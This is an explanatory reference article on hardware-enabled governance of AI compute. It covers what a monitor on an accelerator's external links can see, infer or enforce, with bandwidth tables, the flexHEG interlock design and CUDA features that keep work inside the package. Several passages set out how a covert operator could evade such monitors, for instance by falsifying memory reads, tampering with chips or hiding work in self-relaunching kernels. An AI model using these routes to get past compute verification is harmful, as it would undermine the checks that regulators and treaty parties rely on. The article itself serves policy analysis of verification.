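# What a monitor on an AI accelerator's external links can and cannot see inside the package

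## The accelerator package and the monitor on its links

An AI accelerator is a processor that specialises in the arithmetic of neural networks, chiefly the multiplication of large matrices. Developers train the leading AI models on thousands of accelerators at once, and most of these come from one designer, Nvidia, which makes the chips an obvious place to attach rules. A regulator might want to know how much computation went into a model, and rival states with a treaty might want to check each other for undeclared training. The European Union's AI Act already places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOPs, single additions or multiplications). However, the developers supply these figures themselves, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found no independent technical means of checking them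 in the EU, the United States or the United Kingdom.

Some proposals would place a secure processor, called a link monitor, on the accelerator's external connections, so that all traffic in and out has to pass through it. The monitor's view is limited because manufacturers build accelerators as sealed modules. The memory traffic and arithmetic take place inside the module, and most of the data involved never reaches a wire that the monitor could tap.

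### One request, from the host and back

An accelerator package is a sealed module containing one or more compute dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that hold the working data. In a package with two compute dies, such as Nvidia's Blackwell, a die-to-die link joins them. The host link, usually PCIe, connects the package to the host, the CPU that directs the accelerator. Accelerator links, of which Nvidia's NVLink is the best known, connect the package to other accelerators. Traffic for machines further away goes through a network interface controller, or network card, which connects the server to the rest of the data centre.

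Take a language model with 8 billion weights, small enough for one accelerator. The weights are the numbers that training has fixed and that determine the model's behaviour; inference means running the finished model to get an answer. A question to the model takes this route:

1. Before any question arrives, the host copies the weights from storage into HBM, along with the kernels, the programs that the accelerator will run. At two bytes per weight the weights come to 16 GB. This crosses the package boundary, on the host link.
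2. The question reaches the host over the network. The CPU cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each with a whole number. The accelerator has no part in this step.
3. The host copies the token numbers into HBM. A question of 1,000 tokens, at four bytes each, takes up 4 kB. This crosses, on the host link.
4. The host tells the accelerator which kernels to start and on what data. These instructions form the command stream, and they cross on the host link as well.
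5. The compute dies exchange each token number for a vector, here a list of 4,096 numbers, and pass the vectors through the model's layers. At every layer they fetch weights from HBM, multiply, and produce new vectors. These intermediate results are activations, and one full set of them for the question occupies about 8 MB. All of this stays inside, including whatever passes between two dies.
6. The last layer yields a score for every token that could come next. A kernel picks one, and the host reads back its number. A few bytes cross, on the host link.
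7. Steps 4 to 6 repeat for each further token of the answer, while HBM keeps results from the earlier tokens for reuse. The CPU then turns the numbers back into text and sends it out.

The sizes are this reference's own calculations. Those for the activations use a formula from *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026), which multiplies the number of sequences in a batch by the number of tokens in each, the width of the vector and the bytes per number.

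In training, the accelerator runs the model over a stretch of text, measures the error in its predictions, and works backwards through the layers to compute the gradients, which record for each weight how the error would change if that weight changed. It then adjusts the weights and starts again. There is one gradient per weight, so the example model would need another 16 GB to hold them at two bytes each. None of this data has to leave the package. The host sends in text and commands, and may read back little more than an occasional error figure.

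Avesani and colleagues treat activations, weights and gradients only as candidates for network traffic. These become traffic when the operator divides the work among several accelerators, and what travels depends on how the work is divided. If every accelerator holds a full copy of the model, they exchange gradients. If each holds some of the layers, they pass activations from one to the next. If they share the work of a single layer, they have to combine partial results within that layer. Developers of leading models have little choice but to divide the work. Meta, for example, trained its largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion weights, on 16,000 Nvidia H100 accelerators. A link monitor in that cluster would have had a great deal to record, compared with very little for a monitor on the single accelerator in the example.

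### The flexHEG proposal

The most complete design for such a monitor is called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. The memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024) contains an early form of the central idea, which is that executable instructions would have to pass through a compliance processor before they could load into the main one. Petrie and Aarne (2025) developed this idea in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, part of a series that the British research agency ARIA commissioned. They aim to let a developer prove facts about its accelerator use to people who do not trust it, without showing them the model, data or code.

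One of the design's two main parts is the guarantee processor, a small auditable computer beside the accelerator. It checks the accelerator's use against agreed rules and signs a certificate when the use complies. Its design would be published so that each party could compare it with scans of randomly chosen chips. The rules can change, but the processor accepts an update only if enough parties from a named group have signed it, so no single party can rewrite them.

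The secure enclosure protects the processor and the wiring from physical interference. For checking past use, Petrie and Aarne think it is enough if tampering leaves evidence that an inspector can find. To support a promise about future use, the enclosure would have to permanently disable the accelerator in response to an intrusion, because an operator who no longer cares about detection could remove the guarantee processor.

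The enclosure could surround one chip, a tray, a rack or even a whole data centre. Larger enclosures are easier to design, but technicians have to open them more often. The Llama 3 training run was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, and Meta traced 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed hardware faults. Petrie and Aarne judge that states can probably defeat the best enclosures available today, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate.

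A guarantee processor could work from power readings or from whatever the host's software reports. For stronger assurance, the proposal adds an interlock, a component on the accelerator's main data path. The interlock would be "the only path for data and instructions to enter the accelerator", and from there it could record the flow, stop it, or encrypt it so that only approved accelerators can read what comes out. Part of the reasoning is that each accelerator on its own may appear to be doing ordinary matrix multiplications, and the nature of the whole job shows only in how data moves between them.

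### Positions for the interlock

"The only path" is a strong condition, and whether a design meets it depends on where the interlock sits. Petrie and Aarne list several positions, from the compute die outwards. The table shows each position and the traffic it would cover, which mostly follows from the physical layout.

| Position | Traffic that passes it | Traffic that misses it | Main obstacle |
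|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit block on the compute die | Any path the designer connects to it, potentially HBM, die-to-die, host and accelerator links | Depends on the design | Needs the chip's designer and a new chip |
| Chiplet beside the compute die | The links whose wires run through it | HBM and die-to-die traffic, unless the designer routes them through it too | Little space, and tight limits on added delay |
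| Logic inside HBM | Reads and writes of that memory stack | Commands and data that do not touch that stack | Today's HBM has little or no programmable logic |
| External relay or switch on every link | Host link and accelerator links | HBM and die-to-die traffic | Must keep up with the accelerator links |
| Network card | Traffic between the server and the wider network | NVLink traffic, the host's command stream, and everything inside the package | Operators have their own network hardware and protocols |

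The external relay counts as a link monitor here because everything that enters or leaves the package passes through it. In the example, steps 1, 3, 4 and 6 would go through such a monitor, but step 5 would not.

Petrie and Aarne recommend the network card as the monitor's position for a project by outsiders, because buyers can already replace the card with another maker's product, as Amazon does in its version of Nvidia's NVL72, a rack that joins 72 Blackwell accelerators. The network card is the only path between a server and the outside network, but it is not the only path into an accelerator. In the NVL72, the accelerators reach each other over NVLink through nine switches in the same rack, and the network cards serve the connections to other racks. A job that fits into the rack can therefore exchange all its gradients and activations without sending any of them through a network card.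 *FlexLink* (2025), a paper on speeding up communication between accelerators, gives an example of training a mixture-of-experts model (one that sends each token to a few of its specialised parts). The standard library used only NVLink for the joint communication steps and left the PCIe and network path idle.

One could accept this and treat the whole rack as the sealed unit, with the network cards as its edge. The monitor would then again be on the only data path into or out of the unit, but the unit would be far larger and would hide the communication among its 72 accelerators. A network card may also be able to read HBM by direct memory access (DMA), in which one device reads another's memory without the CPU copying the data. Petrie and Aarne rely on this to make up for what the card misses.

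A monitor can also be placed even further out, where the data centre connects to the outside world, as in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026). The device takes a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of everything that passes in or out, so that an auditor can later demand the original data and check that it matches. It is meant to stop the operator from getting the results of covert workloads out, but according to the paper it does not directly prevent the workloads themselves.

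### Why put the monitor outside the chip

A monitor on the links is appealing largely because it could be deployed sooner than features built into new chips. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that building new features into all the leading accelerator designs would take one to four years, and that the chips already in use would matter for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. The full transition would therefore take 3.7 to 7.9 years. They think a retrofit or a firmware update could reach data centres in two to four years if integration is straightforward, which they do not assume.

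An external interlock can also treat the accelerator as a black box, so its builders have less need to understand or trust the internals, the chip's designer can keep more of its secrets, and a new type of accelerator requires less adaptation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that an accelerator that verifies itself has to be both fast and secure, and that its makers have commercial reasons to favour speed. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's features for confidential computing and for establishing trust in the hardware. Fixing a flaw in the silicon usually means replacing the chip, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. A separate monitor can have a simpler design and a supply chain that both parties have examined.

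Baker and colleagues include taps of this kind among six possible layers of verification. But they think a tap on an individual accelerator's connections to memory or to other accelerators would be very difficult to build, because it means modifying components that move terabytes per second. Nvidia also keeps NVLink proprietary, and manufacturers seal the memory in with the chip. Taps between servers are easier to build, since the traffic is slower and the specifications are more open, but they reveal less of the computation. In either place there is too much data to store, so the monitor has to sample it or process it as it passes. They estimate that a tap that stored everything would fill a one-terabyte drive in between a tenth of a second and ten seconds.

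Their second objection would apply even to a perfect tap. Off-chip devices have to infer the chip's behaviour "from the outside", which leaves room for error and evasion. Baker and colleagues sketch a protocol in which the verifier logs a random sample of the traffic, re-runs some of the kernels on secure machines, and then tries to establish that the cluster ran the declared program and nothing else. They call that last step an unsolved problem. They conclude that off-chip verification suits agreements under which a small undeclared share of computation does no great harm. They expect such agreements to become harder to accept over time, as developers reach the same capability with less computation.

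These objections show that every position for the monitor outside the package has drawbacks. Moving the monitor farther from the chip makes it easier to build but leaves more of the computation to be inferred. Whether that is acceptable depends on the rule being enforced. A limit on training runs that need ten thousand accelerators can be enforced without knowing much about what one accelerator does by itself, but enforcing a ban on running a particular model requires knowing much more.

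Ansari also warns that a design that concentrates everything in one enclosed guarantee processor has a single point of failure, and he found no published answer to how much performance would drop if all of a chip's traffic went through such a processor. Petrie and Aarne offer a partial answer. Their order-of-magnitude estimate is that encrypting all of an H100's NVLink traffic would take the equivalent of about 3% of the chip's computing power. Their estimate doesn't include added delay, which could matter more when thousands of accelerators wait for one another.

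The two sides may also not trust the monitor. Cankaya and colleagues avoid any processor that both sides must trust, and they cite a 2026 survey by Ilhan and colleagues, which concluded that no single technique for verifying a chip's design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. If that is right, it applies to the guarantee processor as well as the accelerator, although a small open design should be easier to inspect.

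### Observing, inferring and enforcing

Arguments about link monitors often run together three questions that have different answers.

The monitor observes only the bytes that physically pass it, and their direction and timing. If the accelerator and the host encrypt their traffic and the monitor has no key, it cannot read the contents but can still observe the sizes and times. In the example, a monitor that can read the contents would observe 16 GB of weights going in, then 4 kB of token numbers and the commands, and a few bytes coming back for each token of the answer.

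Inferring what happens inside the package from traffic on its links always requires assumptions about what the monitor did not observe. For example, a 16 GB transfer before the first question fits a model with 8 billion weights at two bytes each and one with 16 billion weights at one byte each equally well. The command stream might show which is correct, provided the accelerator executes the commands as sent.

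The monitor can enforce a restriction by holding back data or commands, and this may require very little information. A monitor that stops forwarding commands once a licence has expired prevents the model in the example from answering, even if every byte is encrypted and the monitor has no information about the model. But a monitor can only withhold what the accelerator still needs from outside the package. A computation that already has its data and instructions in the package may continue for some time without any traffic on the links.

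Ansari divides the field into monitoring, verification and enforcement, which looks similar, but he sorts mechanisms by their use to a government. What he calls verification normally requires both observation and inference.

### Trusted and untrusted accelerators

What an observer may infer from the command stream depends on whether the verifier trusts the accelerator to run the kernels it receives, on the data it receives, and do nothing else. This trust covers the hardware and its firmware, but the operator (called the prover in this field) remains under suspicion either way. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) describes the prover as a covert adversary, who exploits any gap in the monitoring and complies only where detection is likely. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), an experiment with power sensing, likewise lets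 the operator run any software on the accelerator and gives the verifier control of only the probe.

If the accelerator is trusted, a complete record of the host link can help a verifier reconstruct what happened inside the package. The kernels, the input data and the contents of memory at the start together determine what the chip computes, so a verifier with the same kind of hardware could rerun the computation and obtain the activations that never left the package. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* supports this for inference, concluding that a verifier can reproduce the results of modern inference software bit for bit if it knows a list of settings that affect the arithmetic. The main obstacle is then the amount of computation, since a full repetition takes about as much as the original, so a verifier would repeat a random sample. The verifier also needs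 to know what was in memory at the start, and for one of their schemes Petrie and Aarne switch every accelerator off and on again beforehand to clear it.

Most of this depends on trusting the accelerator. If someone has altered the chip or its firmware, the record still shows which kernels were sent to it, but no longer shows which ones ran. The chip might return the expected answers and use its spare capacity for other work. To catch this, Petrie and Aarne suggest that the guarantee processor recompute a random portion of the results itself. They would like it to match one of the 192 processing units on a Blackwell chip, about half a percent of the whole. But the inputs and outputs of most kernels are in HBM, so a monitor on the links would have to request them through DMA. Petrie and Aarne concede that a sophisticated operator may be able to falsify such reads, because the data passes through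 several components on its way out. An external monitor can therefore watch or block traffic without knowing what happens inside the accelerator, but to check the arithmetic it needs data from inside and some reason to believe that data.

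## How much data movement stays inside the package

One way to estimate how much data movement a link monitor misses is to compare bandwidth inside the package with bandwidth on its external links. For Nvidia's H100, Petrie and Aarne give about 3 TB/s between the compute die and HBM, 900 GB/s on NVLink, which connects accelerators, and 128 GB/s on PCIe, which connects to the host. HBM therefore has about 3 times the bandwidth of NVLink and 23 times that of PCIe. Petrie and Aarne cite these figures to show that an interlock has to be faster the closer it sits to the compute die. The ratios are a poor measure of what an external monitor misses, because the share of traffic that stays inside the package is often far larger than they suggest, and the share of information that stays inside can be far smaller.

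### Bandwidth by accelerator

| Accelerator | HBM capacity | HBM bandwidth | Die-to-die link | Accelerator link | Host link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 80 GB | about 3 TB/s | none (one compute die) | 900 GB/s, both directions | 128 GB/s, both directions |
| Nvidia Blackwell | 192 GB (GB200) or 288 GB (GB300) | about 8 TB/s | – | 1.8 TB/s, both directions | – |
| Nvidia Rubin | 288 GB | 19.2 TB/s | – | 3 TB/s, both directions | 256 GB/s, both directions |
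| AMD MI455X | 432 GB | 23.3 TB/s | about 14 TB/s, both directions | 3.6 TB/s, both directions | 256 GB/s, both directions |
| Google TPU 8t | 216 GB | 6.5 TB/s | – | 2.4 TB/s, direction not stated | – |

A dash marks a figure that none of the sources below gives. For Rubin, Blackwell's successor, the memory and NVLink figures come from Nvidia's specification of the Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, and the host link figure comes from Nvidia's July 2026 article on the chip's architecture. That article puts Rubin's memory bandwidth, which was then 22 TB/s, at 2.8 times Blackwell's, so Blackwell's is about 8 TB/s. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's next-gen Vera Rubin NVL576 AI server* (2025) gives the Blackwell capacities, and Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA reduziert Vorgaben für HBM4-Geschwindigkeit und NVLink-Interconnect* lists NVLink bandwidth for every generation since 2016. The MI455X figures come from AMD's white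 paper, except for the die-to-die figure, which is from Chips and Cheese. For the TPU 8t, Google's current training chip, the memory figures come from heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators*, and the link figure comes from ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps*, which gives it as 19.2 terabits per second. The ratios and worked examples in the rest of this section are this reference's own calculations.

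Makers usually give a link's bandwidth as the sum of its two directions. A PCIe connection of Rubin's generation has 16 lanes at 64 Gbit/s, or 128 GB/s each way, so the table lists 256 GB/s. In HBM, by contrast, reads and writes share the same wires, so a job that only reads can use the whole 19.2 TB/s. If the H100's traffic all flows one way, as when it fetches weights, HBM is about 7 times as fast as NVLink and 47 times as fast as PCIe.

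These are all peak figures from specifications, and they can change. TechRadar's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* reported that Nvidia had quietly lowered Rubin's memory bandwidth from 22 to 19.2 TB/s and its NVLink bandwidth from 3.6 to 3 TB/s. Because both fell, the ratio of memory to NVLink bandwidth rose only from 6.1 to 6.4. The new totals for Nvidia's eight-accelerator Rubin server work out to about 16 TB/s of memory bandwidth per accelerator and a ratio of 5.4.

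The ratio of HBM bandwidth to accelerator-link bandwidth follows no common trend across makers. Nvidia's rose from 3.3 on the H100 to about 4.4 on Blackwell and 6.4 on Rubin. AMD's fell slightly, from 7.5 on the MI355X to 6.5 on the MI455X, because link bandwidth more than tripled in one generation while memory bandwidth grew 2.9 times. Google's ratios are the lowest, at 2.0 on the older TPU v6e, according to Google Cloud's specifications, and 2.7 on the TPU 8t if its link figure sums both directions.

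The host link has fallen much further behind. Between the H100 and Rubin, HBM bandwidth grew more than sixfold while PCIe bandwidth only doubled, so the ratio of HBM to PCIe bandwidth rose from 23 to 75. On the MI455X it is 91. Some systems connect the CPU over a faster coherent link instead. In the Vera Rubin NVL72, that link carries 1.8 TB/s for each pair of accelerators, which lowers the ratio to 21.

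Die-to-die traffic is harder to place in this comparison because it overlaps with both HBM traffic and external traffic. According to HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet*, each of Rubin's two compute dies has its own memory controllers and its own half of the HBM. When one die needs data from the other die's half, the data crosses the link between them, which Nvidia calls NV-HBI. Such a read uses both HBM and the die-to-die link, so adding the two bandwidths would count the same bytes twice. Data for another accelerator also crosses between dies before it reaches a link monitor. SemiAnalysis describes Rubin's NVLink circuits as sitting on a separate chiplet inside the package, and the MI455X has separate dies for its external connections.

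### Decoding with the weights in memory

The ratio of peak memory bandwidth to peak link bandwidth would describe the hidden share of traffic only if memory and links both ran at full speed all the time. An accelerator can run its memory at close to full speed for hours while its links are almost idle.

Suppose an H100 holds a language model with 70 GB of weights, for instance 70 billion weights at one byte each, and writes a single answer for a single user. Generating the answer one token at a time is called decoding. Every token needs all the weights, and the on-die caches are far too small to hold them, so the chip reads the full 70 GB from HBM for each token. At 3 TB/s this takes 23 milliseconds, which limits the answer to about 43 tokens per second. The arithmetic would take only about 0.07 milliseconds per token, because a multiplication and an addition per weight make 140 billion operations,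 and an H100 can do almost 2,000 trillion per second at 8-bit precision. Nvidia's article on Rubin likewise describes decoding as fundamentally limited by the memory system.

The result that crosses the host link is a single token number of about 4 bytes, and NVLink carries nothing. Counting only that payload, the chip moves 17.5 billion bytes inside the package for every byte it sends out. If the host starts 1,000 kernels per token and each start takes a kilobyte (both illustrative round numbers), commands add a megabyte of traffic and the ratio drops to about 70,000 to 1. The host link is still nearly idle, since PCIe could have carried 3 GB in those 23 milliseconds.

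Operators usually run a large model for many users at once, which greatly lowers the ratio. With 64 answers in progress, the chip can read each weight once and apply it to all 64, so it reads 1.1 GB of weights per token, or about 270 million bytes for every byte of output. Mixture-of-experts models lower the ratio further because each token uses only some of the weights. Counting the stored results from earlier tokens, which the 70 GB leaves out, would raise it. The chip also reads these at every step, and they grow with the length of the conversation. With all these adjustments, the ratio is still far above 3 or 23.

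### Caches, registers and one matrix multiplication

Much of the data movement inside the package does not reach HBM either, so a tap on the HBM wires would miss it. The MI455X has 192 MB of second-level cache with a combined bandwidth of 54 TB/s, more than twice that of its HBM and 15 times that of its accelerator links. Its 256 processors have another 96 MB of local memory and cache between them, and each has registers that hold the inputs to its arithmetic units. AMD has also added a multicast function that lets a single memory read supply several processors. ITPro reports that Google's TPU 8i, the inference version of the chip in the table, has 384 MB of on-chip memory so that an AI agent's short-term memory can stay entirely on the chip.

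A single matrix multiplication shows how large the difference can be. Take two square matrices with 8,192 rows and columns, of the kind that a large model multiplies constantly:

- Each entry of the result needs 8,192 multiplications and about as many additions. There are 8,192 × 8,192 entries, which makes 2 × 8,192³, or about 1.1 trillion FLOPs.
- Each matrix has 67 million entries. At 16 bits per entry it occupies 134 MB, so the two operands and the result together come to 403 MB.
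- If the arithmetic units fetched both inputs afresh for every multiplication, they would need 2.2 TB of data. Each entry takes part in 8,192 multiplications, and caches, registers and the matrix units themselves supply nearly all the repeats.

At the MI455X's peak rate for 16-bit matrices, about 5 petaFLOP/s, the job takes 0.22 milliseconds. Moving 403 MB to and from HBM takes less than a tenth of that. (A real kernel would probably move more, since the two operands don't fit into the second-level cache together.)

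If both operands are already in HBM and the result stays there, only the command to start the kernel has to cross the host link. A link monitor would then record perhaps a few hundred bytes for 1.1 trillion FLOPs. If the host supplied the operands and collected the result, the monitor would record 403 MB for the same computation. Operators have a strong reason to avoid this, because sending the operands over the host link would take about 2 milliseconds, roughly ten times as long as multiplying them. Honest operators who run the hardware well would therefore normally keep this traffic inside the package, where the monitor can't see it.

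The two examples also show that the number of bytes moved is a poor measure of computation. Decoding for one user does 2 FLOPs per byte read from HBM, while the matrix multiplication does about 2,700 per byte read or written. Even with a complete count of HBM traffic, one would need some knowledge of the workload to estimate the number of operations, and the same is true of link traffic.

### Bytes and information

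These ratios also don't measure how much the monitor doesn't know. In the decoding example, generating a 1,000-token answer involves 70 TB of weight reads, but these are the same 70 GB of weights read 1,000 times. After the first token, an observer would learn nothing new about the weights' values from the reads, and a monitor that recorded the model being loaded over the host link would have had all of those values before the first token.

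The activations and other intermediate values, *Z*, never cross the links. But if *X* is everything a verifier needs to rerun a trusted accelerator's computation exactly, then *X* determines *Z*, or in the notation of information theory, *H*(*Z* | *X*) = 0. A monitor that has *X* therefore loses no information when terabytes of activations stay inside the package, although recovering them still takes a rerun.

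The same kind of argument supports placing monitors where there is little traffic. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (nacicankaya, 2026) points out that all interaction between an operator and its accelerators, including instructions, inputs and outputs, has to cross the edge of the data centre. If taps there could capture that traffic perfectly, no others would in principle be necessary. The essay estimates the upfront cost of edge taps at less than 0.01% of the data centre's, compared with roughly 0.2% to 1.5% for optical taps on the traffic within it. It describes the traffic between accelerators as raw, low-level mathematics such as activations and gradients, and expects traffic on the slower management and user network to reveal the most per byte about the task being performed. It still recommends inner taps as a second line of defence in case an operator can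 pass hidden messages through the edge.

The argument from *H*(*Z* | *X*) = 0 also requires the monitor to have a complete, readable record of *X*. A monitor installed after the model was loaded has no record of the weights. If the operator encrypts the links, as the H100 allows on PCIe and the MI455X allows on its accelerator links, a monitor without the keys cannot read the weights. In either case, inspecting HBM would provide information that the link record lacks, if the data there is readable.

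### What an observer of HBM would gain

An observer of the HBM wires would see the address of every read and write, and their order. In the single-user example, the reads would sweep through the same 70 GB every 23 milliseconds, so the observer could count the tokens without any access to the links. Regular writes throughout the region that holds the weights would suggest training, because training overwrites the weights at each update and inference leaves them unchanged. In a mixture-of-experts model, the addresses could show which experts the model was using. These are deductions from how such workloads use memory, and the caches would hide some of the pattern. The deductions are most reliable if the observer also knows the kernels, since the operator's software decides where everything is stored.

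If the observer could read the data as well as the addresses, it would have many of the intermediate values. If the accelerator is trusted and the links are fully recorded, these values would only save the verifier from rerunning the computation. They would be much more useful if the accelerator is untrusted, because they show what the chip stored rather than what it should have stored. The verifier could also use them for the random recomputation that Petrie and Aarne suggest.

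Most of the stream would still be redundant, and at Rubin's peak bandwidth a terabyte passes in about 50 milliseconds. For many purposes, a verifier could instead copy the memory's contents at chosen moments. Petrie and Aarne list both checking claims about a model's architecture and taking snapshots for an auditor as uses for access to HBM. A snapshot can be no larger than the memory itself, which is 80 GB on an H100, although the chip may move 3 TB every second. But a monitor outside the package would need 1.25 seconds to copy a full H100's memory at the host link's one-way peak, and 3.4 seconds for a full MI455X. The accelerator would have to pause for that long, or its memory would change during the copying.

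## Computation that runs inside one accelerator without using its links

Only the launch of a kernel has to cross the host link. The launch is a short message that names the kernel, sets the number of threads (parallel copies of the program) and supplies the kernel's arguments. For a large array, the argument is normally just its starting address in HBM. The kernel then runs its loops, reads its data and writes its results inside the package. How long it runs may depend on values already in memory when the launch arrived.

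If a program launches a separate kernel for every operation, the number of commands still follows the amount of work fairly closely. *Ada-MK* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a language model decoding this way needs thousands of launches for every token, and that the launches alone can take up 14.6% of total inference time. For the H100 in the earlier decoding example, which writes 43 tokens a second, even 1,000 launches per token would mean 43,000 launches a second. (This and the section's other unattributed calculations are this reference's own.) To estimate the size of a kernel log, Petrie and Aarne assume only about 10 kernels a second for each accelerator, with 1 kB logged per kernel. Both figures can be realistic, because programmers can divide the same work into many small kernels or a few large ones. Programmers have good reason to prefer fewer launches, and accelerator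 makers have added several features that help reduce them.

### Commands that start more work than they describe

CUDA is Nvidia's platform for programming its accelerators, and a CUDA graph is a recorded plan of kernels, memory copies and the dependencies between them. Nvidia's *CUDA Graphs* explains that the host defines the plan once and can then launch it any number of times. Nvidia's *Constant Time Launch for Straight-Line CUDA Graphs and Other Performance Enhancements* gives timings from a gaming card and a server CPU. The first launch also uploads the description of every operation, which took the CPU 175 microseconds for a chain of 1,025 kernels. Later launches took about 2.5 microseconds plus a nanosecond per kernel, or about 3.5 microseconds for the same chain. These CPU times don't measure bytes on the link, but they suggest that a repeat launch transfers little more than the instruction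 to run the plan again. A monitor installed after the first launch would record the repeat launches but not the plan.

Graphs can also contain branches and loops whose conditions the accelerator evaluates itself. In Nvidia's example loop, a kernel subtracts one from a byte in the accelerator's memory on each pass, and the loop stops when the byte reaches zero. The host sets the byte to 10 and launches the graph once, so the kernel runs ten times. If an earlier kernel had written that byte, the number of passes would not appear in the command stream.

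A running graph can also launch other graphs or queue itself to run again. Nvidia's *Enabling Dynamic Control Flow in CUDA Graphs with Device Graph Launch* demonstrates this with a program that decompresses files. A small scheduler reads the format of the next file from memory, launches the graph for that format, and relaunches itself until no files remain. Launches from the device had less than half the delay of launches from the host. The host must prepare and upload each graph beforehand, and only the host can change it later. During one execution, a graph can start at most 120 others to run alongside it and can have only one relaunch of itself pending. The count of 120 starts again with each launch, so these limits do not restrict how long the sequence can continue. A complete record from a monitor would show which graphs were available to the accelerator, but might not show how often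 each one ran.

An older feature lets a kernel launch further kernels directly. Nvidia's *CUDA Dynamic Parallelism* lists reduced transfer of control and data between host and device as one of the feature's advantages. Every thread that reaches a launch instruction executes it, so in an example from Nvidia, the host launches one kernel with 128 blocks of 64 threads, and that kernel makes 8,192 further launches.

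Even without any of this, one kernel can keep running. The documentation of Triton, a language for writing accelerator kernels, describes persistent kernels as an ordinary technique in which each program processes several blocks of work and stays on the chip until they are all done. Normally, a larger matrix needs more thread blocks, so the launch gives some indication of the matrix's size. With persistent kernels, the programmer usually chooses the number of blocks to suit the chip, and Nvidia's *Work Stealing with Cluster Launch Control* notes that the work per block then depends on the size of the problem. Multiplying two square matrices takes eight times as much work when their sides double, but the launch can have the same number of blocks. The matrix sizes are often among the kernel's arguments, though, where a monitor that can read the commands may find them. Blackwell has a hardware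 feature for sharing out work among such blocks, which Nvidia's *Blackwell Cluster Launch Control* presents as a way to fix uneven loads.

Engineers have even put a whole model into one kernel. The system in *AutoMegaKernel* (2026) launches once, keeps a group of threads on every processing unit, and works through the model's operations without returning to the host. According to the same paper, earlier work had found that two common inference systems, vLLM and SGLang, used at most half of an H100's memory bandwidth when answering with low delay. Dong and colleagues report up to 23.6% more throughput than Nvidia's inference software when handling one request at a time, and they run their version in a commercial advertising system. *MPK* (2025) extends the method to models that occupy several accelerators. The accelerators still exchange data over their links, but the host no longer has to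 schedule each step.

Honest operators use all these features to save time, so a verifier can't treat a sparse command stream as a sign of concealment. If the accelerator is trusted and the record is complete, the record still determines how often each loop ran, but the verifier may have to repeat the computation to find out. Petrie and Aarne cite the halting problem and Rice's theorem, results in computer science showing that no general method can answer such questions for every program by examining its code. They are unsure how much this matters for accelerators. A fixed number of inference steps with an ordinary dense model has no loops that depend on the data, but in a mixture-of-experts model the data affects which experts run.

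### What counts as a self-contained workload

A self-contained workload is a computation whose data and intermediate results stay in one package between its first input and its final output. The host may still send commands, because the definition covers only data. If the package also stores the commands, for example as a graph that relaunches itself, the computation needs no traffic on the external links until it sends its output.

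An inference request is self-contained if the model is already in memory, the host sends the question at the start, the accelerator chooses each token itself, and the host collects the whole answer at the end. Chat services usually show the answer as it is generated, so the host reads each token as soon as it is ready. Those reads transfer only a few bytes per token, but they put the request outside the strict definition, even though nearly all the computation is the same. A model that consults a search engine departs further from the definition because its next step depends on the reply, though the computation between two searches can still be self-contained.

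Fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, can run inside one accelerator without using its links if the model, the examples and the working data all fit in memory. A billion tokens at four bytes each take 4 GB. Training requires about 6 FLOPs per parameter (weight) per token, so one pass over that text with a 4-billion-parameter model requires about 2.4 × 10^19 FLOPs. At 40% of an H100's 16-bit peak of about 10^15 FLOP/s, the pass takes almost 17 hours.

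Operators usually save the state of a training run periodically. A run that does this does not meet the definition, because intermediate results leave the package. On one accelerator, operators could often skip these saves because interruptions would be rare. If interruptions are proportional to the number of accelerators, the Llama 3 run had about one per five accelerator-years.

If the host instead sends in the training text batch by batch, the workload is no longer self-contained, but the text adds very little traffic to the link. The same H100 would process about 17,000 tokens, or 67 kB, a second, about a millionth of what its PCIe connection can carry in one direction.

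Training on generated data can need even less input. An accelerator could play a board game against itself, with the rules written into a kernel, and train a network on the results. A language model could write solutions to arithmetic problems, and a kernel could check them and keep the correct ones for training. In both cases the package needs only the kernels, the starting weights and a seed for the random choices. But if the model writes software and the host's CPU has to run it to check it, every attempt crosses the host link.

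A job split between two dies in one package is also self-contained, but the same job split between two H100s is not, because the partial results have to cross an external link. Whether a job is self-contained therefore depends on how manufacturers package their dies, and more jobs become self-contained as manufacturers put more dies and memory into each package.

### Which models fit

Memory limits what an accelerator can compute without using its links. Mixed-precision training does most of its arithmetic on 16-bit numbers but also keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights. With Adam, a very common method of updating weights, each parameter takes 16 bytes: 2 for the 16-bit weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for the 32-bit copy, and 4 each for running averages of the gradient and of its square. Inference needs only the weights, which operators often round to 8 or 4 bits to save space, usually with some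 loss of accuracy.

The table gives the largest model, in billions of parameters, that each memory size could hold if nothing else were in it.

| HBM capacity | Adam training, 16 bytes per parameter | Inference at 16 bits | Inference at 8 bits | Inference at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 GB (H100) | 5 | 40 | 80 | 160 |
| 192 GB (GB200) | 12 | 96 | 192 | 384 |
| 288 GB (GB300, Rubin) | 18 | 144 | 288 | 576 |
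| 432 GB (MI455X) | 27 | 216 | 432 | 864 |

The real limits are lower, because training also has to store activations, and inference has to store results from earlier tokens. The model with 8 billion weights from the first example would need 128 GB to train with Adam, so it fits on a Blackwell accelerator but not on an H100.

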